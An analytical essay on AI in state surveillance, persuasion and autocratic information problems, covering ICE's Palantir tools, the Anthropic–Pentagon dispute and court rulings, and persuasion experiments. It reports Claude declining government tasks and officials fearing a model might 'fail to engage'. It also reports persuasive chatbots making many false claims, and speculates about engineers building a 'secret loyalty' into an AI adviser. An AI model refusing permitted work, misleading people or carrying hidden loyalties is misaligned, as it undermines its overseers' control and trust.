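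Government databases could match names and plate numbers long before language models existed. But much of what agencies hold is unstructured, such as interview notes, scanned letters, tips and recorded calls, and language models can turn it into something a database can use. They can also confuse two people with the same name, and searching a large population for a few suspects tends to flag many innocent people, in the United States as in China. An American whom police wrongly arrest has a better chance of challenging the mistake in court than someone in China, but that doesn't help a person who never learns that a program put him on a list.

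### What immigration officers use

The clearest public example of this kind of system is in immigration enforcement. In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir, a data-analysis company, a contract worth about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. According to the contract papers, the system is to help ICE choose whom to arrest, track people who leave the country on their own, and manage each case from identification to deportation. The papers list violent criminals, gang members and people who have overstayed their visas as priorities. The Department of Homeland Security's published inventory of its AI uses also includes a Palantir tool that uses a language model to summarise and translate tips from the public.

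It is less certain which data these systems use. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media, citing internal ICE material, reported that another Palantir tool maps possible targets, opens a file on each one and scores how likely an address is to be current. Some of the addresses came from the federal health department, according to the report. Critics allege that Palantir is building a master database of all Americans. The company denies this, and the ImmigrationOS contract papers do not describe one, but they show only what ICE ordered, not anything it may have added since.

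The documented functions resemble the last steps of the system in Xinjiang, where software helps pick out people and officers then go to their homes. But the legal setting is very different. ICE's detention powers apply mainly to non-citizens, and detainees can ask a federal judge to order their release.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

These gaps in the law became the subject of a public dispute in 2026, because a contract that permits "all lawful uses" of an AI model permits anything Congress and the courts have not forbidden. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to its later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" that September. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions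 except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the next day Trump and Hegseth announced that the government would stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", a label usually associated with suppliers that a foreign adversary might control. Three days later his department ordered Claude removed within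 180 days.

The government has a serious argument that an army cannot wait until the middle of an operation to find out whether a supplier's rules allow what it is doing. Claude had already declined tasks from government users, according to the court opinion described in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, and Anthropic and the government had argued over whether their contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. Because Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model, officials had reason to fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", and language models are hard to predict even without such restrictions.

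There is also a democratic case for the Pentagon, because voters choose the president and Congress but not Anthropic's directors. If one company can veto surveillance it considers wrong, another can veto a military operation that most of the public supports. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Pentagon officials also said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they described as already illegal.

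That reassurance depends on what "mass surveillance" means. If the department bought location records on millions of Americans and used a model to analyse them, its lawyers could plausibly call that lawful. In reply to the wider argument, Amodei said the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but the argument over the overseas operation suggests it could be hard to apply.

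### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth had used two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Karen Henderson dissenting |
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Section 4713, from a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
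| Who can pose a risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Was it retaliation? | Yes, and it violated the First Amendment | No, Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The court struck down the designation | The exclusion from Pentagon systems and contracts stands |

Lin doubted that the government really feared sabotage by Anthropic. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record behind the government's actions "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic even after designating it a supply chain risk, which Lin thought inconsistent with such a fear. The government's original order also banned defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, but Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply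 Chain Risk "Designation"* notes that Justice Department lawyers told the court contractors could still use Claude for other work.

The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that training a model to refuse certain tasks fits that description, whatever the supplier's motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Judge Henderson replied that Congress had foreign saboteurs in mind, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

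Both courts could be right about the statutes, because the statutes differ, but their statements about retaliation are harder to reconcile. The Pentagon's argument seems a good reason to buy a different model, which any customer may do. It is a weaker reason for a label that also stops other companies from using Claude in their work for the department, although the majority's worry about contractors' systems failing unexpectedly gives the label some support. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could now use the act against any domestic supplier whose restrictions get in its way.

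Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court, on 13 October. The administration opposed this on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). That forecast is based on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

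### Can one company's refusal work?

After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon could still get AI from other companies. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted "all lawful uses" for classified work. Within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which also allowed all lawful purposes. After public criticism, OpenAI said it had added a term against the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from brokers. Anthropic lost its contract, but its refusal may have led to this limit on surveillance, if the Pentagon observes the term and someone outside can tell whether it does.

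A company's refusal can still cause the government trouble. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and the dispute put the question of domestic surveillance before two courts and the public. Some employees of competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If enough engineers at every leading company refused to build a surveillance system, the government would find it much harder to replace them than to replace one supplier.

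But even if AI companies acted together, they probably couldn't stop the government from using AI to read messages on a mass scale. Sorting messages by topic doesn't need a frontier model, and the government can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. No company could then withdraw the service or see how officials used it. Companies have more leverage over work that only the best models can do, such as advanced cyber operations.

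Writing for EFF, Guariglia (2026) argues in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that the government should not punish companies for declining to conduct mass surveillance. EFF argues more broadly that Congress has to set the limit, so that people's privacy doesn't depend on which supplier wins a contract. In their November letter, EFF and the other groups ask for two of the necessary rules. The government would need a court order to search Americans' messages under Section 702, and it could no longer buy data that it would otherwise need a court order to get.

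This seems right, because a statute would bind every agency whichever model it used, and it would also address the Pentagon's complaint that private companies are making public policy. But it would be difficult to get one through Congress. In June, the House rejected an extension of Section 702 by 198 votes to 218. Many of the objections came from members who wanted a warrant rule, but supporters of that rule have not been able to pass it either. A new law would also need a way to detect violations. The FBI's search counts at least let outsiders see when searches rise, and Congress could require similar counts for the data agencies buy and the private messages they process with AI models.

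## How well does AI persuade, and which country is more open to it?

A government that uses surveillance to learn what people think still needs persuasion to change their minds. In a typical experiment on AI persuasion, researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, let a chatbot argue for the statement, and then ask again. The persuasion effect is the average change compared with a control group that did not hear the argument. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved from 60 to 70, or that a few people moved a long way while the rest stayed put, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

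### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of that year, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. An average chatbot in the experiments shifted people's views by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The paper estimates that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift views by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

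Chatbots were most persuasive when told to present facts and evidence. They moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person's age, party and existing views added less than half a point. This is a reason to doubt that a detailed profile of every citizen would make a government much better at persuading them, though the experiments used ordinary survey answers, not the private messages that a police database can hold.

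Chatbots tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. Fact-checkers, mostly automated, rated 81 percent of their claims as accurate overall. For one version of GPT-4o, the rate was 78 percent under other instructions but only 62 percent when it was told to use facts. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive, because a model told to make things up was no more convincing. Accuracy may have fallen because chatbots that had to make many claims in a few minutes ran out of true ones.

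Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared how well AI and skilled people persuade in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, released in June 2026 and since revised. Their four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. Three of the experiments dealt with British policy issues, and their control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

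| Human persuaders | Preparation | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
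| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Practice against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests its lead might shrink or disappear in spoken conversation, where people can't take in words that quickly.

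People were also bad at noticing when the AI was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied to them.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than survey answers, but giving away part of £1 is very different from changing one's vote.

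Opinions about well-known politicians can be harder to shift. In late 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* that randomly assigned people to a chatbot arguing for one candidate or the other. Two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). The American experiment had 2,306 participants (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The effect was probably smaller in America because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump.

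David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign adverts. The chatbots were mostly accurate, but those supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

Much of the persuasive effect fades. In the British experiments of 2025, between 36 and 42 percent remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the figure for the election study at about a third. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from their later study again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

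A single conversation in the last week of a campaign could therefore matter, while one held a year earlier probably would not. It's unclear whether weekly conversations with the same chatbot would change people's views more or whether people would stop listening.

### A voter can look away

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid for their time. In the comparison with human experts, half of the persuasive conversations on policy lasted at least 14 minutes. Voters who get a political text message aren't paid to read it and can delete it.

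*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Suppose a campaign's chatbot contacts a million voters, 1 percent of them stay to talk with it, and 4 percent of those change their vote. The campaign gains 400 votes. If an advert reaches 600,000 of the same voters and persuades only one in a thousand, the campaign gains 600.

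In two experiments with 10,417 participants, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign adverts and other videos. Once they included the cost of getting people's attention, they estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they thought ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand.

Chen and colleagues' finding seems to conflict with the election study, in which the pro-Harris chatbot was about four times as effective as typical adverts. One reason may be that they told their chatbots to build rapport and show compassion, as door-to-door canvassers do. In the later British experiments, chatbots told to imitate this kind of canvassing were less persuasive than those simply told to persuade. So Chen and colleagues' study probably underestimates how persuasive a chatbot full of facts can be once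 someone is listening, though getting people to listen is still a problem.

It also matters whether people know someone is trying to persuade them. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to the same campaign chatbot. It moved them 12.6 points without a label and about the same, 13.1 points, with a prominent "AI-generated" label. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its purpose, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

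Nearly everyone had already realised they were talking to a machine, so they learned little from the label. Since August 2026, EU law has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI, but not to disclose their purpose. Requiring them to disclose it would probably work better against an honest campaign, but it wouldn't do much against a foreign intelligence service, which would lie.

### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

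A government can benefit from propaganda without changing anyone's beliefs. For example, propaganda can drown out other messages or show people how strong the state is.

The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2017) used leaked emails from a district propaganda office in Jiangxi province to study how the Chinese government drowns out criticism online. They estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. Most of the writers were officials. They praised the country or changed the subject, often in bursts when there was a risk of protest, and rarely argued with critics.

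AI makes this almost free. At 100 tokens each, 448 million posts come to 44.8 billion tokens. At $0.40 per million tokens, a price Google charged in 2025 for a small model's output, they would cost about $18,000 a year. The government would also no longer need to ask a large number of officials to write things they may not believe, when those officials could leak their instructions or do the job badly on purpose. That is a larger change than the saving in money, which hardly matters to a government as rich as China's.

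Haifeng Huang's *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) explains why a government might broadcast slogans that people laugh at. Only a strong government can put the same message in every classroom and on every channel, so doing it shows that the government can also keep order. Huang found that Chinese students with more exposure to political education were no more satisfied with the system of government, but they were more likely to think the state was strong and less willing to take part in dissent.

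If Huang is right, AI could make some propaganda less useful to the state. Publishing a million posts is impressive only if it is expensive or difficult. Once anyone can do it, the number of posts doesn't reveal much about who wrote them. The state would have to show its strength in ways that others can't copy, such as keeping rival messages off every platform. It could also send people messages that mention what they wrote in private the night before, to show them that the Party is watching, even if the messages might not persuade anyone that the Party is right.

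### China as a target

China is more open than the United States to persuasion by its own government and less open to persuasion from abroad. Its rules on chatbots are one reason. Since August 2023, services that offer generative AI to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should test their models on at least 500 questions that a model ought to refuse, and the models should refuse at least 95 percent of them.

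OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so most people there use a model that has passed these tests. Cowhig (2026), a translator of Chinese official documents, writes that more than 500 million Chinese had used AI applications by mid-2026. The controls are not perfect. Anthropic said in September that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had been passing its users' queries to Claude, according to a New York Times report carried by Infobae. If so, some people who thought they were using an approved Chinese model were getting answers from an American one, though Moonshot could still have filtered those answers.

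China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Services must add a visible label and hidden data identifying the company that produced the content, and platforms must check for both. The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggests that the visible label won't make an argument in a chat much less convincing. It could be more useful on a fake video, where viewers need to know whether an event happened. The hidden data may matter more to the police, because it can help them trace a post to the service that made it and then to a user.

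None of the large experiments described above took place in China, so it isn't known how far a Chinese chatbot could move Chinese opinion. Hearing only one side probably makes people easier to persuade on unfamiliar subjects, such as a dispute in a distant country. It may do little when the message contradicts their own experience, such as when they have lost a job. People surveyed in China may also give the safe answer instead of their real opinion.

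A false story that gets past the censors may do more damage in China than it would in a country with a free press. In experiments with Chinese internet users, published in 2017, Huang found that rumours lowered trust in the government. Official denials made people less likely to believe the rumour but often didn't restore their trust. Denials worked better if they came with solid evidence or the support of a public figure people saw as independent, but the Party has spent years making such figures rare.

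Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, gave the New York Times the example of a fake video of Xi Jinping making an announcement. An American who saw a fake speech by the president could check a dozen news organisations that compete to expose it. People in China know that their media stay silent about true stories as well as false ones, so silence about the video wouldn't reassure them that it was fake.

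But the Chinese authorities can delete a video from every major platform within minutes, which no American official can do. They could also put the real Xi on television to rebut a fake. China is therefore likely to have fewer successful rumours than the United States, but to suffer more from each. Huang's experiments support only part of this conclusion, because they didn't compare China with any other country.

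### What the Minister of State Security fears

On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's Minister of State Security, published an article on AI in the journal of the country's internet regulator. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen listed six risks and put politics first. AI, he wrote, was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security." He accused "hostile forces" of using it to mass-produce political rumours cheaply.

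He had in mind methods such as deepfakes, AI-written text and networks of automated accounts, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He called the result "cognitive warfare". He was also concerned about espionage and about cyberattacks, for which he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, though he didn't claim that anyone had used either model against China. He proposed more Party control over AI and stricter government supervision.

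The article is good evidence of what the ministry wants officials to worry about, but weaker evidence of how large the danger is. A security minister has an interest in describing threats that call for a stronger ministry. Chen also published it less than two weeks before Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington, when Beijing had reason to present itself as the victim of American technology.

Still, Chen's fear is plausible. A real fire set off the protests of November 2022, and Chen worries that someone could now provoke a similar reaction with a made-up one.

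### The United States as a target

Almost anyone can try to persuade Americans. Foreign governments can open accounts on American platforms, buy adverts through intermediaries or pay influencers who don't ask where the money comes from. The First Amendment protects much political speech even when it is false. In 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation, which it accused of helping to censor Americans. Voters now depend more on companies and outside researchers to detect foreign influence operations.

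The same openness makes it hard for one group to control what Americans hear. A president who wanted everyone to hear only his side would have to silence newspapers, broadcasters, podcasters and several large platforms, many of which make money by criticising him. Cheap AI gives his opponents more ways to answer. In the British experiments of 2025, additional training made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Local campaign groups and foreign intelligence agencies could run such a model themselves.

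The popularity of chatbots weakens this protection, because a few companies provide the ones that most Americans use. People open them voluntarily, so a company that wanted to influence its users would already have their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the best models, the companies that build them could decide which positions the models will argue for, which would shift power to those companies.

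A company would find it hard to use a chatbot openly for partisan persuasion. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. Known bias also makes a chatbot less convincing. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found this effect when ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. The opponents a company would most need to persuade are also the people most likely to distrust a partisan chatbot.

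A subtle change would be much harder to detect. A chatbot could mention one party's strongest argument a little more often, or describe a scandal in slightly duller language. No single answer would look wrong, so researchers would have to compare thousands of answers to find the pattern. Competition helps, because people who are suspicious of one chatbot can ask another, but it helps less if the government pressures all the companies at once. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order doesn't cover the models the public uses, but a company may prefer to train one model for both the government and the public.

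Chatbots are still far from controlling what Americans know about politics. In a 2025 Pew survey, 9 percent of American adults said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes. That share has probably grown, and many people who don't consider chatbots a news source still ask them about politics. The claim that nobody could monopolise persuasion in the United States seems sound as long as people get most of their political information from other sources. If three or four chatbots became the main way to find out what a candidate had said, the truth of that claim would depend on whether the companies running them remained independent of the government and of one another.

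### Influence operations in both directions

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published by the internet regulator's outlet 网信中国 in 2023, opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. Three months later, a network that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state used AI to manipulate public opinion in Taiwan.

On 13 January 2024, the day of Taiwan's presidential election, the network Spamouflage, which Microsoft calls Storm-1376, posted audio of Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics company Foxconn, endorsing a candidate. Gou had left the race in November and had not made this endorsement. Microsoft judged that the recording was probably AI-generated. The network had also used AI-generated news presenters in videos attacking Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing liked least.

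YouTube removed the recording before many people had heard it, according to Microsoft, and Lai won the election. The operation failed at the step that Chen, Kalla and colleagues emphasise, which is getting people to receive the message. Microsoft said this was the first time it had seen a state use AI-generated material to try to influence a foreign election, but it found little evidence that such efforts had changed opinions.

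Outsiders learn mainly about the operations that platforms catch, so they may not know about the most successful ones. Methods have also improved since 2024. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describing a system that uses AI to build profiles of people and write posts aimed at them. The documents mention campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. They do not show that the company ran a campaign against Americans, and GoLaxy denied building such a system.

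Hackenburg and colleagues report that covert operations now also use AI to hold text conversations. This form of persuasion works best in experiments, but it still requires strangers to reply. Chinese open-weight models used by companies abroad could also convey the Party's views.

Less is publicly known about American operations aimed at China. Reuters reported in 2024 that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to run a secret campaign on Chinese social media. A small group of officers used false identities to spread negative stories about Xi's government, including claims that Party members were hiding money overseas. Reuters couldn't establish what effect the campaign had or whether it continued under Biden, and didn't report any use of AI.

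In 2025, The Intercept described a document listing technology that US Special Operations Command wanted to acquire, including AI systems that could influence foreign audiences. The document shows interest in the technology, not an operation against China. In May 2025, the CIA publicly released videos in Mandarin encouraging Chinese officials to share secrets. It posted them on platforms that China blocks, so people there had to get around the censors to watch them.

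An American operation would face the same obstacle, whereas a Chinese one can replace a hundred accounts after a platform closes them. AI makes repeated attempts cheaper, which helps China more as long as platforms are slow to detect new accounts. The United States would have fewer chances, but one success inside China might do more harm.

Secret campaigns can also hurt the people they are meant to help. Once Beijing knows that the CIA has posed as Chinese citizens complaining about corruption, it can more easily dismiss a real citizen's complaint as foreign propaganda. Chen's article already blames "hostile forces" for political rumours, and a police officer could use the same explanation to silence a local critic.

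## Does AI tell rulers the truth about their country?

A police officer who dismisses a local complaint as foreign propaganda silences a critic and also keeps leaders in Beijing from learning that something is wrong. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less truthfully they tell him what they think and what is happening, so he can't tell whose support is sincere.

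Another economist, Timur Kuran, called what the cheering crowd is doing preference falsification, which means stating in public a political view that one does not hold in private. It can hide how close a government is to collapse. Suppose ten people all dislike the government. One of them will protest alone. The second and third will each join once two people are protesting, the fourth once there are three, the fifth once there are four, and so on. The ruler sees one protester. Now suppose the second person becomes a little braver and will join just one other protester. Her joining brings out the third person, then the fourth, and soon all ten are protesting, though nobody's opinion of the government has changed. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

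AI seems to let rulers learn what people think without asking them, by reading their behaviour. A factory worker may tell a pollster that he is content while he searches for jobs abroad and complains to his sister. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that the desire to concentrate all information in one place handicapped the dictatorships of the last century but "may become their decisive advantage" in this one (quoted in Farrell, 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*). Software might be able to process all that information, which no ministry could.

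### How a model can repeat what the leader believes

The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, think AI could instead leave rulers more deluded. Suppose a government moves farmers into apartment blocks and wants to use AI to find out whether they are happy there. The farmers know that officials read their posts, so they complain less online. Local officials, whose promotion depends on the programme, record the lack of complaints as satisfaction. A model trained on the posts and the records therefore classifies the resettled farmers as content. This confirms what the leadership already believed, so it moves more farmers and treats anyone who still complains as a troublemaker. Others then have another reason to keep quiet, and the next version of the model is trained on data with even fewer complaints.

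Chinese officials have done similar things without much help from AI. Xi presented his campaign against rural poverty as a victory for big data and AI, but later acknowledged that some officials had moved people into urban apartments to improve the poverty figures. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. Farrell and colleagues write that when a new virus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities did not use it, punished a doctor who raised the alarm, and kept announcing "no new cases" until important political meetings were over.

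In both cases, people with careers to protect caused the problem. Better technology evidently doesn't guarantee that bad news reaches leaders, but neither case proves that AI makes the problem worse. Farrell himself later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims".

Eddie Yang, another political scientist, tested part of the argument by running 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo through a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. The model was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Training it on additional censored posts hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved its accuracy significantly.

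This supports the claim that fear spoils the data, but as with Law's similar argument about censors, the problem is probably smaller for large language models. Also, the test was about finding posts to censor, which is not the same as finding out what the public wants.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that even much better AI won't ensure that rulers learn the truth about their country. Once people learn which words or movements attract attention, they avoid them, so the model is always learning from behaviour that has already changed. Officials also inflate threats when the leadership wants vigilance and hide them when it wants calm.

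The point about officials is stronger than the one about citizens. Few people can keep up an act in all their purchases, searches and messages to family. A ruler who read private messages and never acted on them could learn a lot. But each time the police arrest someone for a private message, others learn to be careful, so the ruler has to choose between using the messages to understand the public and to punish it.

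### Why democracies may notice the error

Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that AI can harm democracies too, by spreading disinformation, making public debate more hostile and drowning out real opinions. Contractors for American telecoms companies once sent a federal regulator masses of fake public comments, which were easy to spot because they were nearly identical. A language model could write 20,000 different comments, which would be harder to spot.

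The difference, they argue, is that people outside the government can expose the damage. If a hiring program rejects qualified applicants from one racial group, those applicants can protest or sue. Reporters can investigate, and voters can remove a government that ignores the problem. In China, the leadership could remain unaware of the same bias, because the officials who might notice it share it or fear the consequences of speaking up.

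This seems right about exposing mistakes, but correcting them is harder. A court ruling or a newspaper story changes little if half the country distrusts the court and the newspaper.

### Support that depends on not knowing

Surveys find that almost 80 percent of Chinese citizens support social credit systems. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested how firm that support is. In 2019 they randomly assigned 750 students at three Chinese universities to a control group or one of three treatment groups. The first treatment group learned that the systems help keep order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who caused an accident. The second learned that the systems can punish a citizen for criticising the government, and the third learned both.

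*Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that average support for the system was 7.5 out of 10 and that learning about its political uses lowered support by 12 percent, or roughly 0.9 points. Learning about the drunk driver did not raise support. The fall was larger among students who got their information only from state media. This fits those media's coverage, since only 2.8 percent of 646 items about social credit in three major state outlets were negative, and only one item contained a sentence about possible political repression.

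Many of the students probably meant what they said before they learned more, so this isn't preference falsification. A model that read their minds perfectly would have detected sincere support, and the government could still have been unpleasantly surprised when the facts came out. The surprise might have been modest, since support stayed well above the midpoint of the scale. But students who were afraid to criticise the system may have hidden part of their reaction.

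Propaganda can also reduce the number of complaints a government receives. In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Fisman, Li and Miao (2025) showed people in China short videos about a proposed Public Security Law. Nationalist videos cut the share willing to send the government critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, a fall of 42 percent. Critical videos raised it by 6.6 points. Some of the people who stayed silent may have come to like the law. If others only felt outnumbered, the propaganda made the government look more popular than it was, and any model trained on the feedback would also overestimate its popularity.

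### Why rulers choose worse advisers

A ruler also needs an adviser to interpret the data, and he may prefer one who does it badly. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) explains why with a mathematical model. The ruler can't tell whether he is secure or vulnerable, so he hires an adviser to find out. The ruler can then choose a safe policy, which requires some sacrifice, or a risky one, which requires none but brings him down if he is vulnerable. An adviser who sees danger can report it, or he can say that all is well because the opposition might reward him if the ruler fell.

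Competence makes the lie more tempting. Suppose the ruler is vulnerable one time in five. An adviser who reads the signs correctly 95 percent of the time, and sees danger, can be 83 percent sure it is real. One who is right 60 percent of the time can be only 27 percent sure. If he lies and the danger turns out to be false, the ruler survives and punishes him. In the model, an adviser who sees danger betrays the ruler if the opposition's reward is greater than

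*w + (w + p) × (1 − q)(1 − c) / (q × c)*

Here *w* is the adviser's wage for loyalty, *p* the punishment for betrayal, *q* the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, and *c* the adviser's accuracy. With a wage of 1 and a punishment of 4, the opposition can bribe the expert with slightly more than 2, but would have to offer the mediocre adviser more than 14.

Repression then leads the ruler to choose worse advisers. A ruler who has jailed or killed his opponents can expect the same from whoever replaces him, so he has more to lose and puts loyalty ahead of competence. His government is then poorly informed and more likely to make a disastrous mistake. Egorov and Sonin call this a degenerate autocracy. Their main example is Putin, who gave seven of his former bodyguards high government posts and, before invading Ukraine in 2022, ignored experts who did not support the war.

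But not every dictatorship in the model ends up this way. If the losers of a power struggle survive and can even return to power, as Deng Xiaoping did in China, rulers have less to fear and can risk appointing abler advisers. A committee helps too, because a member who plans to lie can't be sure that his colleagues will lie as well.

The model shows how such a decline could happen, but doesn't prove that it explains Putin's decision. Egorov and Sonin cite research finding that dictators' policies get worse towards the end of their rule. That finding is consistent with the model, but also with simpler explanations, such as old age.

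### What AI would have to change

An AI adviser could be more competent without being more likely to betray the ruler, because the opposition can't tempt it with a ministry. The ruler could then safely use the most accurate adviser available. But the engineers who train the system and the officials who supply its data still have their own ambitions, and one of them might build in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve somebody else. A ruler who can't inspect the system himself needs engineers he can trust, so he again has to choose between the most loyal and the most able.

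AI could also help a ruler catch disloyal advisers early. Egorov and Sonin point out in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, an earlier version of the theory, that a dictator can punish a traitor only if he survives the betrayal. If software that reads officials' messages identified traitors before they acted, the ruler could hire more capable people at less risk.

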